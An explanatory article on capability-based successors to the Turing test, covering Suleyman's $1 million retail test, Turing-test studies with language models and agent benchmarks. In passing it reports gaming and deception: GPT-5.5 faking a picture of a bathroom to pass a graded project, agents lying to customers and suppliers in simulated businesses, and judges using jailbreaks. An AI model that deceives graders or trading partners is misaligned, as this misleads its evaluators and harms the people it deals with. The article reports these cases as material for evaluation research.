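# Modern Turing tests: judging AI by what it can do

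## The imitation game and the proposal to replace it

A modern Turing test is a test of artificial intelligence (AI) that scores what a system achieves in the world instead of how human it seems. The name comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. In 2023 he proposed giving an AI system $100,000 to see whether it could turn the money into $1 million. Others have proposed different tasks with the same aim. Suleyman wanted to replace the game that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell a machine from a human.

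### Turing's game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question of whether machines can think. Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think", and if those came from ordinary usage, an opinion poll would settle the question, which he thought absurd. He therefore replaced the question with a game with plain rules, which he called the imitation game.

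In the first version of the imitation game, the players are a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which of them is the man. Their answers are typewritten so that their voices don't reveal who is who. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought that her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator chooses wrongly as often as before. Later in the paper, Turing gives the woman's part to a man, which comes close to the version researchers usually run today, in which a human and a machine each claim to be the human.

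Turing asked whether any imaginable digital computer could play the game well, and he made no claim that the computers of 1950 could. Typed questions let the interrogator raise almost any subject (his examples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess endgame) while keeping appearance and physical strength from affecting the result. He also conceded that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a human and lose for that reason. We therefore learn much from the game only when the machine plays well.

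Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He meant this as a prediction about progress, not as a pass mark. He also did not say how much the interrogators should know about machines or whether they should have any reason to try hard, and both omissions matter when someone claims that a machine has passed.

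### Language models play the game

In earlier three-party trials with older language models, interrogators picked out the machine more than nine times in ten. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reported a very different result, first as a 2025 preprint and then in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), an account of the study for general readers, explains that a language model is a program that has learned the statistical patterns of a vast amount of text and writes by predicting the next word in a sequence.

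Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had two chats on a split screen, one with another participant and one with an AI system, and five minutes to question both. The interrogator then chose the witness who seemed human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. After exclusions, the two studies yielded 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

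The main contestants were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Each played with two different prompts, which are written instructions that a model receives before it starts. The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave some context, such as recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had first tried five prompts on seven models and kept the prompt and the two models that did best. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the plain prompt, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules.

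The table gives the win rates that Jones and Bergen report, meaning the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. If interrogators guessed at random, each machine's win rate would be 50%. The last column comes from a later study with longer conversations.

| Witness | Prompt | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
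| GPT-4.5 | persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | plain | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | plain | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | none | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | plain | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |
| GPT-5 | persona | – | – | – | 59% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real human in nearly three out of four games and did significantly better than chance in both groups. The evidence for Llama is weaker, because it counts as passing on the grounds that its win rate was not significantly below 50%. Among the undergraduates it won 49 of 108 games, which is too small a sample to distinguish a true win rate of 50% from one of 40%.

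Inattentive judges would pick any system 50% of the time, so even a poor one could meet a pass condition of "no worse than chance." The test included ELIZA to check for this. Interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine about three times in four, so they were not simply guessing.

Without the persona, the same two models fell to 36% and 38%. Among undergraduates both were clearly below chance, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen do not think this undermines the pass. They argue that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train the same manner into a model so that it needed no prompt. The reply is fair, but the pass belongs to a model combined with a character that people had written for it and selected because it worked. The models given only the goal did not reliably produce such a character.

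Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a further study with 205 Prolific participants in which every conversation lasted fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), a borderline significant lead over the humans. Llama's win rate stayed at 56%. Interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before but got no better at spotting either model.

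A serious remaining objection is that most interrogators did not try very hard to expose a machine. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning, which Turing had expected to be the focus, in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators were the few who typed something bizarre or used a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. The data don't show whether these tricks worked or whether sharper people happened to use them. Interrogators also received no feedback between rounds, so they could not learn from their mistakes. On this view, the study found that language models can fool casual strangers, and a pass should require interrogators with training and something to gain from being right.

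Turing's own wording counts against the objection, because he wrote of an "average interrogator" and five minutes of questioning. The models passed by that standard. Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 in its persona were right 27% of the time, well below the maximum of 70% that Turing had predicted. People who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, did no better. But Jones and Bergen say they have yet to test experts, practice and incentives, among other things, so the result has been shown only for lay judges in short conversations.

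Even if a system fooled the experts too, nobody would know what it could get done, because Turing deliberately kept that out of the game. His witnesses may brag about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". A machine that can only describe a good business plan would give the same typed answers as one that can carry it out.

The win rates do not track ability either. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, scored no better than a rule-based program from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 doubled its win rate when it was given a character to play, though it had gained no new skill. Some abilities count against a player. Judges' verdicts were among the most accurate when they cited a witness's lack of knowledge, so a model has to feign ignorance to play well. Turing expected a good machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Jones and Bergen suggest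 reading the game as a test of humanlikeness instead of intelligence. Humanlikeness is still worth measuring because a convincing fake person would be useful to a fraudster, but it is a poor guide to whether the same system could run a shop.

### Suleyman's test

Suleyman had made this complaint before the study existed. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that he had told Bloomberg the Turing test reveals nothing about what a system can do or understand, or whether it can plan. The following month, *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposed testing whether a machine can have a meaningful effect in the world, rather than whether it is intelligent. To pass, an AI would have to successfully carry out the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with "just a $100,000 investment".

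Under Suleyman's proposal, the AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts, and create and run marketing campaigns. GPT-4, then the leading model, could already outline a strategy and draft the advertising copy. Suleyman thought the harder part was combining many such tasks into one long project with minimal oversight.

A language model cannot do any of this on its own, because it produces only text. The systems that people now test for such work surround the model with other software. Suppose the shop needs 500 water bottles. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names an action and its details. In this case, the action is placing an order, and the details are the supplier and the quantity. The surrounding software reads the request and sends it to the supplier's API (application programming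 interface), a channel through which one program can request an action from another, such as placing an order or sending a payment. The software then adds the reply, either an order number or an error message, to the model's input text, and the model chooses the next step.

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, seeing their results and continuing towards a goal. Larger jobs may involve several agents. An orchestrator is an AI that divides a task among other AIs, perhaps one for advertising and one for customer complaints, and combines their work.

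In 2023 these parts existed in rough form. Suleyman pointed to AutoGPT, a program that let a language model chain tasks together, and LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with such models. He thought three things were missing. One was hierarchical planning, the ability to break a large goal into smaller ones and keep them all directed at it. The others were a reliable memory and access to accurate, current data about things like components and shipping.

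The AI would do the work, but a human would approve its decisions at various points, open a bank account and sign the contracts. In an interview that September with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Suleyman called the phrase "minor human oversight" a slightly cheeky but very significant part of the test. His examples were registering the company and managing the bank account. Managing an account gives a person much more control than opening one, because whoever manages it sees every payment and can stop a bad one. Quietly blocking the AI's worst purchases could make the difference between profit and loss. Suleyman set no limit on how many approvals a passing system may need.

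He called a system that could pass artificial capable intelligence (ACI), meaning AI that achieves complex goals in the real world with little oversight. He placed it between the AI of 2023 and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a still hypothetical AI that would match people across all intellectual work. He complained that public debate kept jumping from one to the other and missed the stage between them, where the economic effects would start. He expected a pass to be a "seismic moment for the world economy", because a vast range of business tasks needs only a computer and most of the world's output passes through screens in some way. The essay then goes much further and describes AI systems that help win elections or take enemy territory. Success at selling goods online would not show that AI can do these things, and the essay gives no separate argument that it can.

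Suleyman wrote that giving AI agents real tasks raised urgent questions of safety and ethics. He did not urge anyone to run the test, and said there should be a discussion "and, likely, a pause" before anyone put such a system into live use. He wanted the test to serve as a warning that AI had entered a new phase, but fully passing it requires a live system with real money and real suppliers, so the warning would come only after someone had put into use the kind of system he wanted people to discuss first. A simulated business avoids this problem but leaves out whatever its designers failed to foresee.

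In the 80,000 Hours interview, Suleyman also described the test without reference to money. He spoke of moving from judging machines by what they say to judging them by what they can do, and asked whether they can use APIs, how persuasive they are with humans, and whether they can get other AIs to do things. If everybody had that power, he said, it would start to look like "individuals having the power of organisations or even states". He was discussing whether companies should keep publishing their most advanced models for anyone to download. He had in mind models two to four orders of magnitude beyond those of 2023, and said explicitly that he was not talking about the current ones.

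The three questions and the $1 million task only partly overlap. An online shop needs to use APIs constantly, and it needs some persuasion, since suppliers haggle and customers have to want the product, but it may not need a second AI. An extremely persuasive system could still go broke by ordering too much stock. A judge couldn't be sure which of the three abilities explained a profit or a loss at the end of the trial, so each ability needs its own test.

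### The forecasts

Suleyman has estimated several times when AI might pass his test. In the July 2023 essay, he wrote that something like it "could be as little as two years away", meaning mid-2025 at the earliest. When Wiblin pressed him, he said he had called it plausible within two years, and only with the minor human oversight. He did not commit to a pass by 2025 in either statement, and he has not treated the test as already passed in later remarks. According to notes on a December 2025 podcast interview, *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), he expected agents to pass within two years, or by the end of 2027.

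In January 2026 he restated the test in a single sentence, asking whether an agent can take $100,000 and "legally turn it into $1 million" (quoted in Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, a brief for the news app Inshorts). He named ACI as the next big milestone he was watching for on the way to AGI.

A month later he reportedly shortened the forecast. According to an unsigned summary of his interview with the *Financial Times*, Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), he believed that models would pass during 2026. The evidence for that date is thin. Press coverage of the interview focused instead on his prediction that AI would automate white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Angelo (2026) reported that prediction the next day in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, and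 in May the University of Technology Sydney published a sceptical commentary that criticised the attention it had received (UTS, 2026). The summary's date is consistent with the December forecast, since a pass in 2026 would also fall within two years.

Whether these forecasts come true depends on which wording a judge applies. The 2023 instruction specified a retail web platform and a limit of a few months. The January 2026 sentence requires the AI to stay within the law but omits the platform and the deadline, so an agent that made its million by trading shares over five years would qualify. That agent would fail under the 2023 wording and also under the February version, in which, as Stellar Moments reports it, the AI has to invent a product, build a business around it and market it.

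## Deciding what counts as a pass

Anyone running a modern Turing test should write down the pass condition before the system starts work, because it is too easy to change afterwards. A tester who finds $600,000 in the account after six months could call it a near pass, extend the deadline or decide that the target was arbitrary. Suleyman's own wordings of the test differ, so citing him does not settle the rules. The tester has to choose what outcome to score, how much of it is enough, how long the system gets, what people may do for it, which conduct disqualifies it, and whose results to compare it with.

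### Four proposals

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test", in a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably, so a system that doesn't pass still gets a score. He took the jobs from official classifications. The examples in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner, so a system without a body could never score 100%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the test as more demanding than asking a robot to earn a university degree.

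In January 2026, Andrew Ng, who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, proposed a smaller version in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). The test subject gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. Skilled professionals can take the same test, and neither they nor the machine know the task in advance. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng hoped to reduce hype about AGI, and wrote that it would be good if every system fell short.

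Ng does not say how many jobs a machine must do. He objects that any fixed set of questions covers only a small part of intelligence, but a week of call-centre work has the same limitation. A test would need many judges and many kinds of work to support a claim of generality.

The "economic Turing test" associated with Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, again hides the candidate's identity, as Turing's game did. As usually described, an employer contracts a worker for a month or more without knowing whether it is a person, and a machine passes the test for that role if the employer would choose to hire it. Employers who had not agreed to this would be deceived for weeks, so a tester would need firms that know some of their contractors may be machines.

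| Test | Outcome | Threshold | Time | Human help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | jobs done | acceptable work; the score is the fraction of jobs | not stated | not stated | people in those jobs |
| Suleyman, 2023 | money made in online retail | $100,000 becomes $1 million | a few months | approvals, bank account, contracts | nobody |
| Ng | a work task, after training | as good as a skilled human | several days | feedback during the task | a skilled professional |
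| Mann | a hiring decision | the employer would hire | a month or more | not stated | a human contractor |

Only Suleyman's January 2026 restatement, with its word "legally", makes staying within the law a condition of passing.

### What speaks for each choice

The great advantage of using profit as the outcome is that customers decide the result by paying, so no panel has to judge the marketing plan. But profit also depends on the market, the season and what competitors do, and it takes months to appear. Holding a job tests whether a system can learn, take criticism and keep going, though the result depends on an employer's opinion. Testing whether a single piece of work is accepted is much cheaper and easy to repeat with another system, but it doesn't show whether the system can find a customer.

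*Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), compares Suleyman's test with eight other definitions of AGI or related ideas. It proposes a scale for ranking AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. Morris and colleagues liked that Suleyman had chosen a complex, multistep task that people value, because most AI benchmarks look little like real work. They also found his test narrower than OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They prefer a reading of ACI that keeps the complex real-world tasks but doesn't require the million dollars.

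"Levels of AGI" places Suleyman's formulation at the level "Competent AGI", which requires a system to match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. That seems generous, because a system could run a shop very well and still be hopeless at teaching, diagnosis or law. Passing the retail task alone would not show that it had reached that level.

Suleyman's tenfold return is a memorable target but a poor measure, because a system that loses everything and one that makes $300,000 both fail, although the second would be a remarkable machine. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, judged tests partly by whether they help researchers make progress, and a bare fail helps them little. A fixed threshold is still useful when someone will act on the result, such as a regulator who wants a trigger for new rules. The tester can report both the profit and whether the system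 passed.

The time limit determines what kind of skill the test rewards. The several days Ng proposes are affordable, but too short to show whether a system remembers in the third month what it promised a supplier in the first. With no limit, a system could succeed through patience rather than skill, because money invested at 7% a year grows tenfold in about 34 years with no decisions after the first.

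The framework by Morris and colleagues offers a useful principle for deciding what human help to allow. They argue that a test should measure what a system could do without requiring its deployment, because deployment brings in legal and social obstacles unrelated to ability. Suleyman's test deliberately requires deployment. A tester can remove much of the resulting problem by letting a person do whatever the law reserves for people, such as signing a contract, as long as that person only carries out the AI's decisions. If the person also advises the AI or vetoes its decisions, the result partly reflects human judgement.

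The meaning of a pass depends more on the comparison group than on any other choice. Outselling the median person shows little, because the median person has never run a shop. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, and set their "Competent" level at the 50th percentile of that group and "Expert" at the 90th. None of the four proposals uses a firm for comparison. But Suleyman spoke of individuals gaining the power of organisations, and supporting that claim would require comparing one person who has the AI with a staffed company.

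The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns against relying too heavily on comparisons with humans. People designed human tests to tell humans apart, so the tests don't check for abilities that all humans share. New technology also tends to change how work is done, so a machine may be very useful without matching a person at the old job. An AI-run shop might answer every customer within seconds, even at three in the morning, and still choose its products worse than a human would. Profit is a better measure here than a job-for-job comparison because it doesn't require the AI to work the way a person does.

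### The case for a better imitation game

Replacing the imitation game entirely would give up some of its advantages. Judges in Turing's game can ask anything they like, as Ng points out, whereas developers can tune a model to a published set of questions. The game also doesn't require a live business or put anyone's money at risk. Using trained and motivated interrogators would address the main complaint about Jones and Bergen's trials.

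*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, summarises a further argument for keeping the Turing test. Its proponents accept that no single test is definitive, but they hold that evidence accumulates, as it does when we judge other people, and that performance in the test is part of that evidence.

This is a good reason to keep the game as one test among several, but it doesn't show that the game measures what a system can get done. Judges in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran Turing tests, could reward the wrong thing. According to Ng, a program needed to imitate human typing errors to fool them. Mann's proposal keeps the useful part of the game, which is that the judge doesn't know who did the work. A tester can do the same for any outcome that depends on opinion by removing the names before a grader sees the work.

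### Grading paid work

Testers who cannot wait months for a profit can grade finished pieces of work instead. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, published in 2025, does this for 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and others in the same occupation compared the AI's result with a human's without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work wins or ties.

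In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on whole freelance projects. They began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and dropped those that did not suit a standard test. They recruited 358 freelancers, collected 550 projects and, after checking them, kept 240 in 23 categories. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the work and the result that a professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. The AI gets the brief and the files and must produce the whole result. The team keeps 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train on the answers.

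Human evaluators then compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports a 94.4% agreement rate among them. Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators know which result is the human reference, which could make them harsher on the AI.

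When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5's score was first published as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* noted that the earlier figure covered 218 of the 240 projects and would have been 14.6% if the model had failed the other 22.

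Better models account for only part of that rise. The original agents could spend at most $30 on a project. In July the limit was $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and each project could run for up to 24 hours. The Center for AI Safety had also added a second AI that criticised each result until it approved the work or the money ran out. The published scores don't separate the effects of the models, the harness and the larger budget. A tester should publish the budget and harness beside any score.

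The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had calibrated on older models. The judge ranked the newer models in roughly the right order but accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished bathroom. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to catch this, and current AI systems are weak at operating such software.

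The two benchmarks can give very different results for the same model. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten professionals in about 71% of GDPval comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, Scale Labs lists it at 2.5%. Both scores count wins and ties against a professional, so the scoring rule explains little of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as specific kinds of work common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration, which current models do well. The projects in their own benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, include animation, architecture and product design, and the agent has to deliver everything the client ordered. A project can fail because one file is missing or a house changes shape between two drawings. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* also attributes the difference in scores to the content and context of the tasks.

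A tester cannot fix this by choosing projects of a certain length. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that take humans longer. The models failed to transcribe a piece of music, which is quick work for a trained musician, but finished some coding in minutes that takes a person hours.

The result also depends on how much credit a benchmark gives for partly finished work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, another benchmark of professional work, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 77.4% but a pass rate of only 45.9%. Someone could truthfully report either number as the result.

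Even a perfect score on such benchmarks would fall well short of Suleyman's test. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and the Remote Labor Index for the research institute Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client and projects whose success shows only later, such as improving a website's position in search results, and a shop depends on both kinds of work. Graded projects are a cheap first filter, since a system that fails most of them is unlikely to run a business well. Passing them would justify the expense of a longer trial.

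### Objections to a money target

*The Turing Test Is Dead, Long Live the Turing Test* (Hackaday, 2023) points out that most people would fail Suleyman's test, and adds that by this measure most of us aren't intelligent either. But Suleyman's argument requires only that passing shows something important, not that failing proves a lack of ability. Turing defended his own game the same way when he conceded that a thinking machine might lose it. Still, if nearly all competent shopkeepers would fail, the test cannot tell a competent AI from a useless one. Testing human sellers under the same conditions would show where a reasonable threshold lies.

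Hackaday also suggested that a simple spreadsheet script that picked mutual funds might pass if it had enough time. A deadline and a requirement that the profit come from selling products prevent this. But if enough unskilled systems try, one can still reach almost any profit target by luck.

Others objected that making money is not intelligence. Gizmodo mocked the test as an idea that only the wealth-obsessed technology industry could have produced. Morris and colleagues argue more carefully that economic value in general may miss artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, though some of both may show up indirectly in a book's sales or a chief executive's success. Suleyman can accept all of this, since he asks people to stop being distracted by consciousness and look at near-term capabilities, in a passage of his book quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Artificial Capable Intelligence*.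 Testers who want to study intelligence can instead measure mental abilities directly, as the framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) is designed to do.

The reply works only if people don't read too much into a pass. A profit in retail supports a claim about ability in retail, and perhaps in similar businesses. Press coverage went further from the start. Fortune wrote that the test would require the reasoning skills "that make human intelligence unique".

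The objection about harmful conduct is harder to answer. Morris and colleagues warned that a test aimed only at profit could introduce alignment risks, meaning the system might pursue its target in ways its makers never wanted. A shop can make money by posting fake reviews, selling goods it knows are unsafe or refusing refunds it owes. AI agents have already lied to customers and suppliers in simulated businesses. Suleyman later added "legally", which helps, but some harmful conduct is legal, and illegal conduct often goes unnoticed for months.

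Subtracting fines from the profit would make matters worse, because cheating would be profitable whenever the expected fine was smaller than the gain. Any breach has to fail the system outright, and someone has to check its messages and accounts for breaches. With these two rules, the objection to the test is much weaker, though it is still a good reason to start in simulation.

Finally, developers optimise for whatever target a test announces, a complaint Ng makes about nearly all current benchmarks. The danger is smaller with a real business than with an exam, because there is no answer key. A developer who spends years training a system to run profitable shops ends up with the ability the tester wanted to detect. Optimising becomes a problem when the system learns one narrow trick, such as selling a single product that happens to do well on one platform. Ng's remedy is to keep the task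 secret until the test begins. A retail test can publish its rules but keep the type of product secret until then.

### A worked specification

A tester might want to know whether an AI system can start and run a small online shop as well as an experienced human seller. This claim is more modest than Suleyman's, and testing it would take twenty stakes of $10,000, or $200,000 in all. Comparing medians keeps one unusually successful shop from determining the result. Other testers could defend different figures, as long as they publish them before the test begins.

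| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| System | The developer fixes the model, harness and instructions before day one. Any later change ends the run. |
| Outcome | Net profit from selling physical goods, after refunds, fees, taxes and the cost of running the AI. Unsold stock counts for nothing. |
| Threshold | Over ten runs, the AI's median profit is above zero and no lower than the human sellers' median. |
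| Time limit | 180 days of trading, then 60 days to settle refunds and unpaid bills. |
| Human help | A person opens accounts, signs contracts and does whatever else the law reserves for people, exactly as the AI directs. If anyone gives advice or blocks a decision, the run counts as a total loss. |
| Legal limits | The AI fails the whole test if it breaks the law or the platform's rules, or deceives a customer or supplier, in any run. |
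| Comparison group | Ten people who have each run a profitable online shop for at least two years, with the same money, time and software. |
| Secrecy | On day one the tester draws ten product types at random and gives each to one AI run and one human seller. |
| Judge | An auditor with no stake in the result reads all accounts, messages and logs before announcing it. |

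## Testing the use of APIs and other software

An AI that ran an online shop would do most of its work in software such as an order system, a supplier's website, a payment service and an inbox. The first of Suleyman's three questions is whether an AI can use APIs. It is also the easiest to test, because testers can check the computer's exact record of what the AI changed.

### One tool call

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary online shop where an AI agent handles customer service. One customer wants to exchange a pet bed for the cheapest version. Before the conversation begins, the harness gives the model a description of every tool it may use. The exchange tool needs the order number, the items to send back, the replacements and a payment method for any difference in price. The model puts these details in its tool call, which the harness passes to the shop's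 program.

The program checks that the order exists, that it has reached the customer and that the replacements match the old items. If a check fails, the program returns an error message such as "Error: order not found". Otherwise it changes the database and confirms the exchange. The model receives the reply and then tries again, uses another tool or writes to the customer.

A request can pass all these checks and still be wrong. If the model mistakenly picks the second-cheapest bed, the program will make the exchange anyway, because it has no information about what the customer wanted. A test therefore needs its own check that the model did what the customer asked.

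### A task, some rules and a check

The tester first needs an environment that returns to the same starting state before every run, so that changes made by one agent don't affect the next. In τ-bench, the environment is a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets fifteen tools and a written company policy. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see.

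The pet bed request is part of a harder task. The customer also wants to exchange an office chair and return a water bottle, but the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can do only one, she wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent has to look up the prices, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and then make only the return.

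When the conversation ends, a program compares the whole database with the correct one. The two must be identical, and the agent's messages must contain both amounts. How the conversation reached that result doesn't matter. An agent would fail if it said it had made the return but never called the tool, or if it made the return and then changed something else in the database.

Yao and colleagues point out that this check can miss a policy violation. The agent must get the customer's confirmation before a return, but the database looks the same whether or not the agent asked. Similarly, when the agent should refuse a request, the correct database is the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing may pass.

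GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline booking tasks. Those scores are now out of date, but one experiment from the paper is still useful. When the researchers removed the written policy, GPT-4o's score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so an agent can mostly guess them. A tester who wants to know whether an agent follows rules should include some that nobody would guess.

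A successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), gives tools to the simulated customer as well as the agent. *MUA-RL* (2025) compares τ²-Bench's telecoms tasks to technical support, where the agent cannot fix everything itself and must get the customer to do some of the work.

It is doubtful that a language model makes a realistic customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how far simulated customers' behaviour diverged from that of human customers on τ-bench's 165 tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users unreliable proxies for human ones. Yao and colleagues had noticed their own simulated customer accepting a lamp without checking its features. They pointed out that real customers differ in skill too, but that doesn't show that real people make the same mistakes. Scores from tests with simulated customers are safer for comparing two agents than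 for predicting how many real customers an agent would serve correctly.

### Many tools at once

A working shop uses more than fifteen tools from different companies. Many of these tools now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a model discover tools, send requests and receive results. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,000 tasks with 36 real MCP servers and 220 tools. For each task, the agent gets about fifteen tools on average and needs about four, none of which are named in the request. Nearly all the tasks need tools from at least two servers. Because the servers are real, the agent runs into limits on how often it can send requests and temporary faults that a simulated service would usually leave out.

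Meta's Muse Spark did best with 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 78.2%. The margins of error overlap, so the order among these three means little. All three models have successors. An automated analysis attributed only 37% of the failures to the tool calls themselves. In the rest, the model had misunderstood the task, stopped too early or drawn the wrong answer from correct results. OpenAI's o3 Pro, an older model that is strong in mathematics, made no tool call in 40% of its failures.

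The scoring limits how well these results apply to a shop. An AI judge compares the agent's final answer with a list of facts it should contain, and the agent passes if it earns at least 75% of the credit, so an answer with three of four facts right passes. The judge checks only this answer, not what the agent changed along the way. This makes MCP-Atlas a good test of finding information through APIs but a weaker test of placing orders or sending payments.

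*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks, each with its own script to check the final state of the software. The tasks cover 32 applications, including WooCommerce, which runs online shops. In one task, the agent has to find students' homework in an email inbox, run each program to see whether it works and enter the marks in the course software, counting only each student's latest submission. Li and colleagues host the email and course software on their own machines, because a realistic Gmail inbox would require hundreds of accounts and a reset before every run.

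The best model in October 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, completed 38.6% of the Toolathlon tasks. That year-old figure is a poor guide to current models. Toolathlon's hand-written checking scripts also take a lot of work to produce. Bandi and colleagues note that benchmarks with such scripts have stayed below 250 tasks, and they accepted an AI judge so that theirs could have 1,000.

The cheapest way to test tool use is to have a model simulate the tools, but this makes the results harder to check. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) had one model, Kimi K2.5, play the agent, the tools and the user, while an AI judge scored the agent. The agent averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right procedure but got only about 60% of the required tool calls right. An agent can follow the right procedure and still order 5,000 bottles instead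 of 500, so testers should be wary of any score for the overall procedure. Because the tools were simulated, there was also no database to show whether an order had gone through.

### Working through the screen

Some supplier portals and official forms have no API that an agent can use, so the agent has to work as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OSWorld is the usual test of this skill. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), each task starts from a saved copy of a complete virtual computer, and a script inspects that computer when the agent has finished.

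A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, and current agents can complete most of them. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the OSWorld-Verified version, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers have reported scores above the human level.

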